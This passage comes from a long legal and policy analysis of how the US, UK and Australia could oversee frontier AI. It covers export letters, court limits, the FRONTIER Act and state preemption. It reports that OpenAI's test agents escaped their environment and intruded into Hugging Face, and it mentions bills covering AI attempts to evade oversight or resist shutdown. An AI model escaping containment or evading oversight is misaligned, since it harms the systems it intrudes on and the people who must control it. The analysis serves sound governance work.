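OpenAI might have other obligations under the Act. If the agent copied personal information, that may count as collection by OpenAI, and a company doing business in Australia must collect such information lawfully and fairly. The Information Commissioner can investigate without a complaint, and a court can impose a penalty of A$50 million or more for a serious breach.

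Criminal law might be more useful in Australia than in the United States. Australia's federal Criminal Code forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, but prosecutors must show that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. They can try to prove a company's intention by showing that its culture tolerated or encouraged the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required obedience to the law. Repeated escapes from test environments could be relevant evidence. A prosecutor would still have to link the access to something that OpenAI's staff did.

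Australia also has emergency powers over infrastructure. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, operators must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. A minister can authorise directions to an operator if an incident threatens the country's stability, defence or security and no other regulatory system can respond effectively. These powers apply to the operator under attack, so a minister couldn't use them to make OpenAI shut down its agent in California. They probably wouldn't cover a portal that the government runs itself either.

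The Cyber Security Act 2024 created a Cyber Incident Review Board, which is probably a better fit. Once the immediate response is over, the board can examine an incident that involved new methods or raised serious public concern. It can require some organisations to hand over documents, and it aims to draw lessons without assigning blame. A parliamentary committee could also hold a public inquiry. Either could find out when OpenAI learned of the access and why it didn't tell Australia sooner, though both would have trouble compelling witnesses in the United States.

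### How the three compare

The next table sets the older laws of the three jurisdictions against the five tasks of oversight. It leaves out the AI Act.

| Task | United Kingdom | EU data-protection law, as Italy used it | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what developers do | Voluntary access for AISI; regulators can demand information in their own fields | Strong for personal data, weak for capabilities | Privacy investigations; little on unreleased models |
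| Assess the risk | Strong technical expertise, no binding role | Risks to people's data only | Mainly risks to data and infrastructure |
| Set requirements in advance | Sector rules, none for frontier models as such | Yes, for data and age checks | Privacy and infrastructure rules |
| Stop a dangerous activity | Broad emergency regulations, apparently never used | Fast orders, used on several chatbots | Directions to infrastructure operators |
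| Respond to an incident | Mostly reports from victims | Reports within 72 hours from the organisation responsible for the data | Reports from victims; no-fault reviews afterwards |

British incident reporting should improve if the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill passes. According to 10 Downing Street, the bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would also extend the rules to data centres. Most reports would still come from the organisation under attack, not the AI developer.

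Britain could probably repeat what Italy did, because it kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In an urgent case, the ICO can require a company to comply with an enforcement notice after 24 hours. It would first have to find a privacy violation, which might not be hard, since developers train their models on large amounts of personal data. But if officials used a privacy violation as a pretext to stop a model they feared for other reasons, they would have to let it return once the developer fixed the privacy problem.

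## What limits would courts impose?

American courts would probably let the government demand a developer's test results, but not let it ban the publication of a model without giving reasons. It is harder to predict how they would rule on orders like the June 2026 export letter to Anthropic. The letter's legal basis was doubtful, but Congress has closed the usual route for challenging such letters, so a company could lose even if it had the better reading of the law.

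### Who decides what a statute means?

For forty years after the 1984 case *Chevron*, judges usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best. They can still give weight to the agency's view, particularly if the agency has held it consistently for a long time.

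The order to Anthropic treated any foreigner's use of a running model as an export. BIS had told companies since 2009 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, which would count against that reading. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds more evidence against it in the regulations. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release of it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

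The government would probably reply that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which a rival developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But an engineer can also work backwards from object code to source code, with difficulty, and the regulations still don't treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The distillation argument is also much weaker against a hospital that sends a few hundred queries than against a customer that sends millions. If a judge simply looked for the best reading, Commerce would probably lose.

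*Loper Bright* matters less for section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information he considers "necessary or appropriate". The Supreme Court accepted in that case that words like "appropriate" can leave an agency discretion. A court would still decide the limits of that discretion, for example whether questions about pathogens are closely enough related to national defence.

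### What does the tariff ruling imply for other emergency powers?

President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners, and the rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. The Act lets the President "regulate" imports and lists eight other verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", but none of them gives him the power to raise revenue. The Constitution gives that power to Congress, which has expressly mentioned duties whenever it has delegated tariff powers to the President.

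The reasoning in the tariff ruling would not stop a President from using IEEPA to cut off foreign customers of an AI model, because the Act lets him "prohibit" exports and other transactions. But if he made developers pay the Treasury a percentage of their foreign sales, the payment would look like a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids. IEEPA's exception for "informational materials" remains a bigger obstacle to an outright ban than the ruling is.

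Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) explains that under this doctrine, Congress must speak clearly to delegate decisions of vast economic or political significance. The Court had already used similar reasoning to stop the Biden administration from cancelling $430 billion of student debt and from imposing a vaccine mandate on 84 million people. In each case, the administration had claimed a very large power based on vague wording. A President's claim is also weaker if no previous President used the statute in the same way.

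A nationwide licensing scheme for frontier training, based on the Defense Production Act's power to "allocate" materials and facilities, would have both problems. The Act doesn't mention AI licences, and no President has used the allocation power to make an industry safer by holding it back. A questionnaire for 15 companies would have neither problem. A letter that restricts one model falls in between, because it names a single company but, by Anthropic's account, led to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

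The outcome might depend on whether the justices see the case as domestic or foreign. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett refused to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine. They also refused to exempt foreign affairs, at least for tariffs. The three dissenters would have exempted foreign affairs, and the other three justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary, so only three justices applied it to a foreign-trade power. But all three dissenters had joined a 2022 decision that used the doctrine against a domestic climate rule, so there could be six votes for applying it to a licensing scheme for American data centres. This gives an administration a reason to present its AI restrictions as export controls.

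### How much review does an export letter get?

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 is the main source of the notice-and-comment process for new rules. It also makes agencies explain their rules and lets anyone harmed by a rule ask a court to set it aside as unlawful or arbitrary. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) removes most of these protections. Its section on administrative procedure exempts work under ECRA from the APA's requirements on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with two exceptions that mainly concern penalties. A company is therefore entitled to a hearing when BIS wants to fine it for disobeying a letter, but not when it receives the letter.

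ECRA also requires the President to tell two congressional committees in advance about proposed amendments to the export regulations. BIS can avoid this step too, because a letter to one company doesn't amend the regulations.

A challenger can still claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard that claim is to win. BIS had put a Chinese textile company on its list of restricted foreign buyers for using forced labour. The company pointed out that the provision behind the list refers to threats such as weapons and terrorism, not human rights. The court answered that another clause lets the Secretary take any action necessary to carry out ECRA unless the law otherwise prohibits it. To win, the company had to show that BIS had plainly violated a "clear and mandatory" limit, not just that it had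 misread the statute.

Under this standard, most of the arguments against the June order become much weaker:

- Lutnick's order went far beyond the countries named in the regulation he cited. But the D.C. Circuit doubted that breaking a regulation, as opposed to a statute, can support an *ultra vires* claim at all.
- The House's bill on remote access suggests that BIS lacked that power. But the textile company made a similar argument about a pending bill, and the court replied that a bill may simply settle a dispute about existing law.
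- Commerce had apparently not identified the technology through the process that ECRA requires for interim controls. This is the best argument for a challenger because the requirement is in the statute itself. The government could still rely on the clause about any necessary action.

The ruling predates *Loper Bright*, but its basic standard should survive because *Loper Bright* rests on the APA's instruction to judges to decide questions of law, and under ECRA that instruction does not apply. In 2025 the Supreme Court repeated the D.C. Circuit's description of an *ultra vires* claim as a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate throw in American football that rarely succeeds. *Loper Bright* does make it easier to challenge the extra deference that the D.C. Circuit gives to the executive's legal readings on national security, but the basic standard would be hard to meet even without that deference.

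An order can also end before a court rules on it. Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It asked a judge to vacate the order, which it said had done "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on the complaint. Judges normally dismiss a case once the dispute is over, except when a government action ends too quickly to litigate and is likely to affect the same party again. The order lasted only 18 days, but Legion would also have to show a reasonable chance that it would lose access in the same way again.

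### Are code, weights and answers protected speech?

Constitutional claims have a better chance because ECRA doesn't clearly exclude them, and the Supreme Court won't assume that Congress meant to. The most important one for AI models is a free speech claim under the First Amendment.

In the 1990s, Americans needed a licence to put strong encryption software on the internet, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him. It held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. The requirement lacked the necessary safeguards because officials had no clear criteria or firm deadline for a final decision, and applicants could not go to court. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the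 government loosened the rules before the rehearing. A second appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected speech. EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls, argues that restricting AI models raises the same concerns.

The comparison works well for a developer's training code, which other programmers can read and learn from, but less well for weights. The 1999 panel stressed that it wasn't calling all software expressive, and LawAI argues that weights are purely functional because they tell a computer what to do but people can't read them. However, researchers study published weights to understand how models work, so the distinction isn't perfect. A court could reasonably treat weights as partly expressive and ask whether the government has an important aim unrelated to the ideas in them, and whether the restriction is much broader than necessary.

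The government can sometimes pass that test. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied it to the law against TikTok and upheld the law because of the risk that China would collect Americans' data. But Congress had passed that law after long public debate. Judges would probably put less trust in a letter from one department that had published no evidence.

A model's answers look more like speech than its weights do, but it is unclear whose speech they are. The model has no rights. The developer could argue that it shapes the answers as an editor shapes a newspaper, and American users could claim a right to receive information. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Foreigners abroad can't rely on the First Amendment, so an order that affected only them would be fairly safe from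 this challenge. The June order also took the models away from Americans, but the government could argue that this was Anthropic's choice.

The lack of judicial review protects an export letter from an ordinary lawsuit, but it becomes a problem for the government if weights or answers count as speech. It was one of the faults that the 1999 panel found in the encryption rules.

### Due process and retaliation

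The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a fair chance to respond. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the June letter. In an emergency, the government can act first and hear the company afterwards, so the short deadline alone doesn't establish a violation. The letter's lack of detail is a better ground for complaint. In an earlier case, President Obama had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned American company, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

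The government would reply that nobody has a right to trade with foreign countries, a principle the Supreme Court accepted more than a century ago. Anthropic could point to its existing customer contracts, which are a kind of property. It could also argue that it had no time to comply without cutting off Americans.

Even so, courts may require only a little process. In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and rejected the company's due-process claim. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let the company contest it. Commerce could probably protect a future export letter by adding a summary of the evidence and an invitation to respond.

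A retaliation claim depends on motive. The company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something serious enough to discourage such speech, and that the government acted because of the speech. Officials can defeat the claim by showing that they would have acted anyway.

The two rulings on the Pentagon's designations show how much a decision can depend on which motive the court accepts. Judge Rita Lin found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The D.C. Circuit treated the case as only a contract dispute. Judges can also read the facts in the government's favour. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit relied on instances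 of Claude refusing government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

The evidence that the June order was retaliatory is suggestive but weaker. In *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, Brown asks why a flaw was too dangerous for users in allied countries but acceptable for Americans. Her question casts doubt on the security rationale, but export law can only restrict foreigners, so the different treatment might reflect the limits of the statute rather than a hidden motive. David Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier dispute, and Anthropic would need internal messages or similar evidence to prove that it was.

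### A demand for test results, followed by an export letter

Suppose BIS hears that a developer is about to release a very capable model. It uses section 705, assuming Congress has kept it in force, to demand the company's test results on hacking and biology. The results alarm officials, who send a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person gets access.

| Limit | Demand for test results | Letter blocking release |
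|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the statute | Good case on hacking, weaker on biology | Good case for risky transfers of weights, poor case for all foreign use |
| Major questions | Very little risk | Some risk if a widely used service has to close |
| Judicial review | A court can examine the demand before enforcing it | Only for plain violations of a clear limit, or of the Constitution |
| Free speech | Low risk if the answers are factual and confidential | High risk for open weights, lower for a closed model |
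| Due process | Low risk, because the company has time to object | Depends on whether BIS shares its reasons and evidence |
| Retaliation | Low risk unless BIS questions only its critics | Depends on what officials said and how they treated rivals |

The government's legal position is strongest when it makes a single demand for results on hacking. If a company refuses, BIS can ask a court to enforce the demand, and judges usually do so when the questions are relevant and not too burdensome. Refusing is also risky for the company because wilful refusal is a crime.

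BIS would face a separate problem if it used the survey answers to justify an export letter. If emails showed that BIS had wanted the answers only as evidence for the letter, and not for the purposes of the Defense Production Act, the company could call the survey a pretext. BIS could reduce this risk by demanding records under ECRA's own authority, though the company might then dispute whether ECRA covers its model.

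The letter is weakest against a developer that wants to publish its weights. A company with a closed model could in principle check its users' nationality and keep serving Americans, but nobody can screen users of a file that anyone may download. The licence requirement would therefore effectively ban publishing in the United States, much as the old encryption rules did.

A judge might still hesitate to suspend the letter early in the case. The company would have to show that it was likely to win, that waiting would cause it irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favored it. A month's delay might cost the company a lot of money. But if the judge let it publish the weights and the government turned out to be right about the danger, a later ruling could not undo the release.

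### Arbitrary power or necessary speed?

Critics object to unpublished, company-specific orders even when the orders are lawful. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, judges the June order by the traditional principles that people should be able to know the rules and adjust to them in advance, that officials should act only where they have clear authority, and that like cases should be treated alike. He points out that the public learned of the order from Anthropic, not the government, and that other developers with similar models received no such letter. At a House hearing in July, Representative Pramila Jayapal also raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement, according to S&P Global.

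Defenders of speed and secrecy can point to Nvidia's redesign of its chips to fit the published limits. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day," as quoted by LawAI. A public comment period on a dangerous model would give hostile governments weeks to use or steal it. A detailed public explanation of a jailbreak could teach attackers how to repeat it. Officials may also have to act before they fully understand a model. Government lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like ordinary hardware.

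These are good reasons to act before explaining, but they don't justify withholding an explanation indefinitely. Once Anthropic had switched its models off, the emergency was largely over, and officials could have given the company the unclassified evidence within days. These reasons also don't explain why officials took no action against comparable models from other developers.

BIS's list of restricted foreign buyers raises similar complaints about secrecy and delay, and Moloney (2025) proposes a compromise. The officials who decide on listings would give each company a fact-based reason and cite the part of ECRA that supports it. BIS could do the same in its letters to developers, adding a classified annex where necessary, and each letter could expire on a set date unless BIS renewed it.

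Brown doubts that better rules would help much, because any power to block a model leaves room for political favouritism. That is probably true, but written reasons would at least let a company compare its treatment with a rival's. They would be more useful if Congress also restored ordinary judicial review. Under the current ECRA, a court could find BIS's reasons unconvincing and still have to leave the letter in force.

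## What would existing powers still leave uncovered?

Even if officials used every existing power well, the United States would have no binding safety standard for frontier models, little control over how developers train and test them, and no settled procedure for stopping a model and letting it restart. Congress could fill some of these gaps with a statute, but it would also have to fund an agency able to enforce it, because the bodies doing the work now are small or have other responsibilities.

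### Staff, money and access

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much of the government's technical testing, but Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A Commerce Secretary could probably close it without a vote in Congress. The table compares CAISI with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and an established safety regulator.

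| Body | Budget | Access to what it oversees | Power to stop an activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 | By agreement with developers | None |
| BIS | About $191 million in fiscal 2024, for all its work | Can demand information for defence surveys | Can require an export licence |
| AISI | £100 million to start its predecessor in 2023 | By agreement with developers | None |
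| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Over $900 million in fiscal 2024 | Inspectors based at every operating power plant | Can shut a plant down |

BIS has legal power over exports but relies on CAISI, which has expertise but no legal power, to assess models. The nuclear regulator has both legal power and expertise, and it recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates.

Governments find it harder to hire technical specialists because AI developers pay more. The ordinary federal pay scale had a maximum of $191,900 in 2024, and AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. Leading developers advertise research jobs with base salaries above $300,000. AISI had still hired more than 100 technical staff by 2025, so some specialists will accept less money to do this work.

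A House discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, FedScoop reports. That is ten times its 2024 allowance, though Congress would have to fund it in a separate spending law. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government can't build this kind of expertise in days or even months, so it should start before it knows exactly which rules it will need.

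Authority is also split among agencies. The National Security Agency designates covered frontier models, BIS restricts exports, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department pursue companies that break the law. A developer can therefore satisfy one part of the government and still be surprised by another, as Anthropic was in June, when Commerce restricted a model whose safeguards officials had helped test.

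A new administration can revoke its predecessor's executive orders in a day. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended developers' reports to Commerce and the requirement to assess AI risks in each sector every year, before BIS had finished its rule on quarterly reporting. If that rule had taken effect at the start of 2025, Commerce would have had about six rounds of reports by July 2026, which officials could have used to see how developers' training and security had changed. The government also lost practice in questioning developers, which a new order would not restore immediately.

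### The Hugging Face intrusion as a trial case

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models, including an unreleased one. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first. According to OpenAI's own technical report, the company worked out several days later that its agents were the likely cause. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and restarted it later that month.

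| Stage | Existing power that could have required something | Did officials use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reports under section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Not since January 2025 |
| Internal testing | Questions about containment from BIS or the FTC | No public sign of it before the intrusion |
| Escape | None that clearly lets an official shut down the agents at once | No |
| Discovery | No general federal duty on OpenAI to report | Not applicable |
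| Disclosure | Subpoenas from Congress, the FTC or the states | Some, but only after the companies had gone public |
| Resumption of training | A court order, if officials could show a violation of law | No |

At the first two stages, the government had a usable power and did not use it. A survey of how developers contain their models would not have prevented the escape by itself, but a worrying answer might have led CAISI to press OpenAI for changes.

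The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent could also have ordered better safeguards before the escape, but no official could make the committee's technical decisions.

Even an emergency power such as section 606(c) of the Communications Act would have been useless during the escape, because nobody in government appears to have known in time that there was anything to shut down.

State law might not have required a report either. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state and federal proposals, describes the state definitions as generally requiring actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. OpenAI could have argued that an intrusion in which nobody was hurt did not qualify.

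OpenAI did not need any official's permission when it restarted its training. The letter 15 states had sent in August was not binding. No agency had published conditions for a safe restart, so outsiders had no standard for judging OpenAI's new safeguards.

Taken together with the June order to Anthropic, the intrusion points to five gaps:

- No existing rule says how safe a frontier model must be, or how securely a developer must contain it during tests.
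- Officials can ask about training and internal deployment but have little power to change either.
- The developer has no general duty to report an incident it causes, even when the victim has one.
- No settled procedure says who may stop a model, on what evidence, and what the developer must do to restart it.
- Once a developer publishes a model's weights, officials have almost no hold on the copies, and export law generally exempts published software.

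### What the proposed bills would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act draft on 4 June. Saxena reports that they split it up because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. They put the rules on catastrophic risk into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on the developers that earn and spend the most.

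| Gap | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Licensed auditors judge whether safeguards are adequate | Similar, and a regulator sets minimum requirements for safety plans |
| Internal deployment | A channel for reporting risks from the developer's own use | Risk summaries every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
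| Stopping a model | No such power among its main provisions | Emergency orders |
| State laws | Overrides laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Overrides new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

Both texts would also require a report within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

#### A standard based on costs and benefits

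The FRONTIER Act would judge a developer by whether its safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $500 billion and it has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster:

expected loss = 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

On a simple reading the model would pass easily, even though many people would refuse a one-in-a-hundred chance of such a disaster. The company and its customers would also get most of the benefits, while everyone would bear the risk. American nuclear law is stricter in this respect, because the regulator must ensure adequate protection of the public whatever it costs the operator.

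Licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations, would apply the standard to the largest developers at least every six months. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports this arrangement for using the industry's own specialists and letting Commerce step in only when a catastrophe is imminent.

Developers may hire whichever verifier is least demanding. Bullock expects this race to the bottom under Illinois's audit law, under which the developer pays the auditor and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules. The FRONTIER Act would require conflict-of-interest rules and let the regulator revoke a verifier's licence. This should help, though the developer would still choose and pay its verifier.

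A verifier's recommendation would also have limited force. The developer would have 14 days to say what it had done or planned to do in response. The FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the reports, but no specific fine for rejecting the verifier's advice. Bullock found a similar weakness in the June draft. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. The regulator's minimum requirements would therefore matter a great deal, because developers would have to meet them.

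#### Internal deployment and incident reports

The FRONTIER Act would do the most to close the reporting gap. A developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a non-lawyer, interprets this requirement as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. That interpretation seems right, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

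This duty might not have given the government much warning in July. The public knew within days of OpenAI working out that its agents were responsible. A cosponsor, Erin Houchin, mentioned that week's escape when the bill was introduced, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The duty would matter more if a company preferred to keep quiet, or if its staff noticed trouble long before they traced the cause.

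Another House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would allow seven days to report an incident. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Commerce would choose which models to cover based on their capabilities and would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Selecting models by capability is harder than counting operations but could include a small, dangerous model. The bill would also cover attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, so officials might learn of attempts that failed.

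Employees are another source of warnings. The June draft would protect those who report violations of federal law, but Bullock objects that a legal experiment might still be dangerous. He prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also cover warnings about a substantial and specific danger to the public. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no whistleblower section.

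#### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts 45 days at most. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
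2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. Every order must state what would end it. The Secretary has to lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed.

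Anthropic had none of these protections in June. The procedure would also cover training and internal tests, which the export letter mostly did not cover. But until the final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under the bill they could still have ended without a court reviewing them on other grounds.

The bill would bar any federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model by other means on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might avoid this limit by giving a different reason. A future Secretary could cite foreign military intelligence, as the June letter did, and continue to rely on export law, although the developer could argue that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

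An order requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face intrusion probably caused much less harm. Commerce could argue that the same agents might attack a hospital next, but it would need evidence that such an attack was impending. The government could therefore receive a prompt report of an escape and still have no power to delay the next test.

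Developers disagree about whether anyone outside the company should be able to block a model's release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed federal framework could not stop a release, whereas Anthropic proposed tests like those for aircraft, with a government power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Anthropic's proposal would fill more of the gap because the government could act on a failed test without having to show that disaster was imminent.

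#### Open weights and smaller models

The FRONTIER Act would treat publishing a model's weights as a significant change to how the developer makes the model available, so the developer would have to publish a new report on the model's risks by the time it released the weights. An emergency order could block the release in advance, but it would be of little use afterwards, because it would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with the developer, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

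Many open models, including DeepSeek-V3, would fall below the bill's threshold. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the regulator could raise this threshold but not lower it. That restriction makes sense if the main worry is burdening small companies, but increasingly dangerous models could fall outside the law as training became more efficient.

According to the same commentary, the bill probably does too little to set up its own regulator. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive the reports. The bill lets this official charge developers for registration but provides no general budget, and it leaves out the draft's $100 million a year for CAISI. If Congress created these duties without funding them, the office could struggle to read the reports it received.

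### Should a federal law override state laws?

The dispute over state law is probably the biggest obstacle to passing any of this. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors meant it to override state frontier safety laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States could still protect children, regulate companies that merely use AI, and enforce general laws such as those on consumer protection.

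The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants a single AI rulebook. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument, that conflicting definitions and duties are costly to comply with, especially for small businesses. But this argument is weaker for overriding frontier safety laws, because they mainly apply to a few very large companies.

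State legislators object that they are acting because Congress hasn't. In a letter, 203 of them from 42 states opposed the June draft's three-year freeze (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). One signatory, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, told a December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Bullock supported most of the draft's safety rules but thought its override of state laws would make the whole bill harmful, because courts might strike down any state law that a company could obey only by changing how it trained a model. He would accept federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents that replaced state rules on the same subjects.

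The FRONTIER Act comes closer to that exchange, but states could apparently lose the power to enforce their own rules months before federal ones replaced them. Its override of state rules has no delayed start, while developers would have up to a year to publish their safety plans and Commerce would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports.

Trahan has since proposed a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A minimum would let states keep developing their laws, but someone would have to decide whether, for example, a state rule with a shorter reporting deadline but a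 narrower definition of an incident was stricter overall.

The Trump administration has also used existing powers to try to weaken state AI laws. A 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them, and the FTC has proposed a statement that some of them conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports a privacy group's objection, similar to Representative Lieu's, that the administration lacks the power to override these laws. If these efforts succeeded before Congress acted, they would remove some of the few binding rules on frontier developers without replacing them.

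### Do old powers teach Congress or let it wait?

There is some evidence that using existing powers has helped Congress write better legislation. The June draft appeared eight days before Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, and its main provisions included no way to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act, introduced three weeks after Commerce lifted the restrictions, has about 16 pages on emergency orders. Its requirements for written reasons, a hearing and published conditions address the main complaints about the June letter. The sponsors almost certainly knew about the restrictions, though they may have had other reasons for adding these requirements.

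The intrusion at Hugging Face probably had less influence on the bill's text. New York and Illinois had already chosen the 72-hour deadline that looks like a response to the intrusion, and the text is dated only two days after OpenAI identified its agents.

Congress can learn only from the information it has. The June order became public within hours because Anthropic announced it, but little is public about the reports under Executive Order 14110, the August testing framework or the FTC's investigation. Officials may have learned a lot from all three, but that knowledge could disappear when they leave. Congress could subpoena much of this information, and the new Democratic majorities have promised to issue many subpoenas.

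Existing powers can also make a new statute seem less urgent. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also thinks the administration's voluntary testing framework amounts to de facto licensing. If so, the White House can get much of what it wants from developers without giving them a right to a hearing or to reasons for its decisions, and it has little incentive to sign a bill that would limit its discretion. Bullock expects that without legislation, national security agencies will continue to handle dangerous models in a "haphazard, legally suspect, case-by-case" way.

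Waiting to legislate can be sensible when nobody knows which rules will work. A law passed in 2026 might set a threshold or testing method that soon becomes obsolete, and Bullock worries that Congress might not return to the subject for years. That is a good reason to let a regulator update technical rules. Reporting duties, trained staff and a clear emergency procedure would be useful under almost any later law, so the risk of obsolescence is a weak argument against them.

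The dispute over state law and rivalry between committees seem to have slowed Congress more than any belief that existing powers are enough. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it might take over part of their work. Public indifference does not explain the delay. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including a majority of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

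Congress has learned a fair amount from the use of existing powers about stopping a model, but very little about training or internal tests. Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote on the FRONTIER Act in December. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
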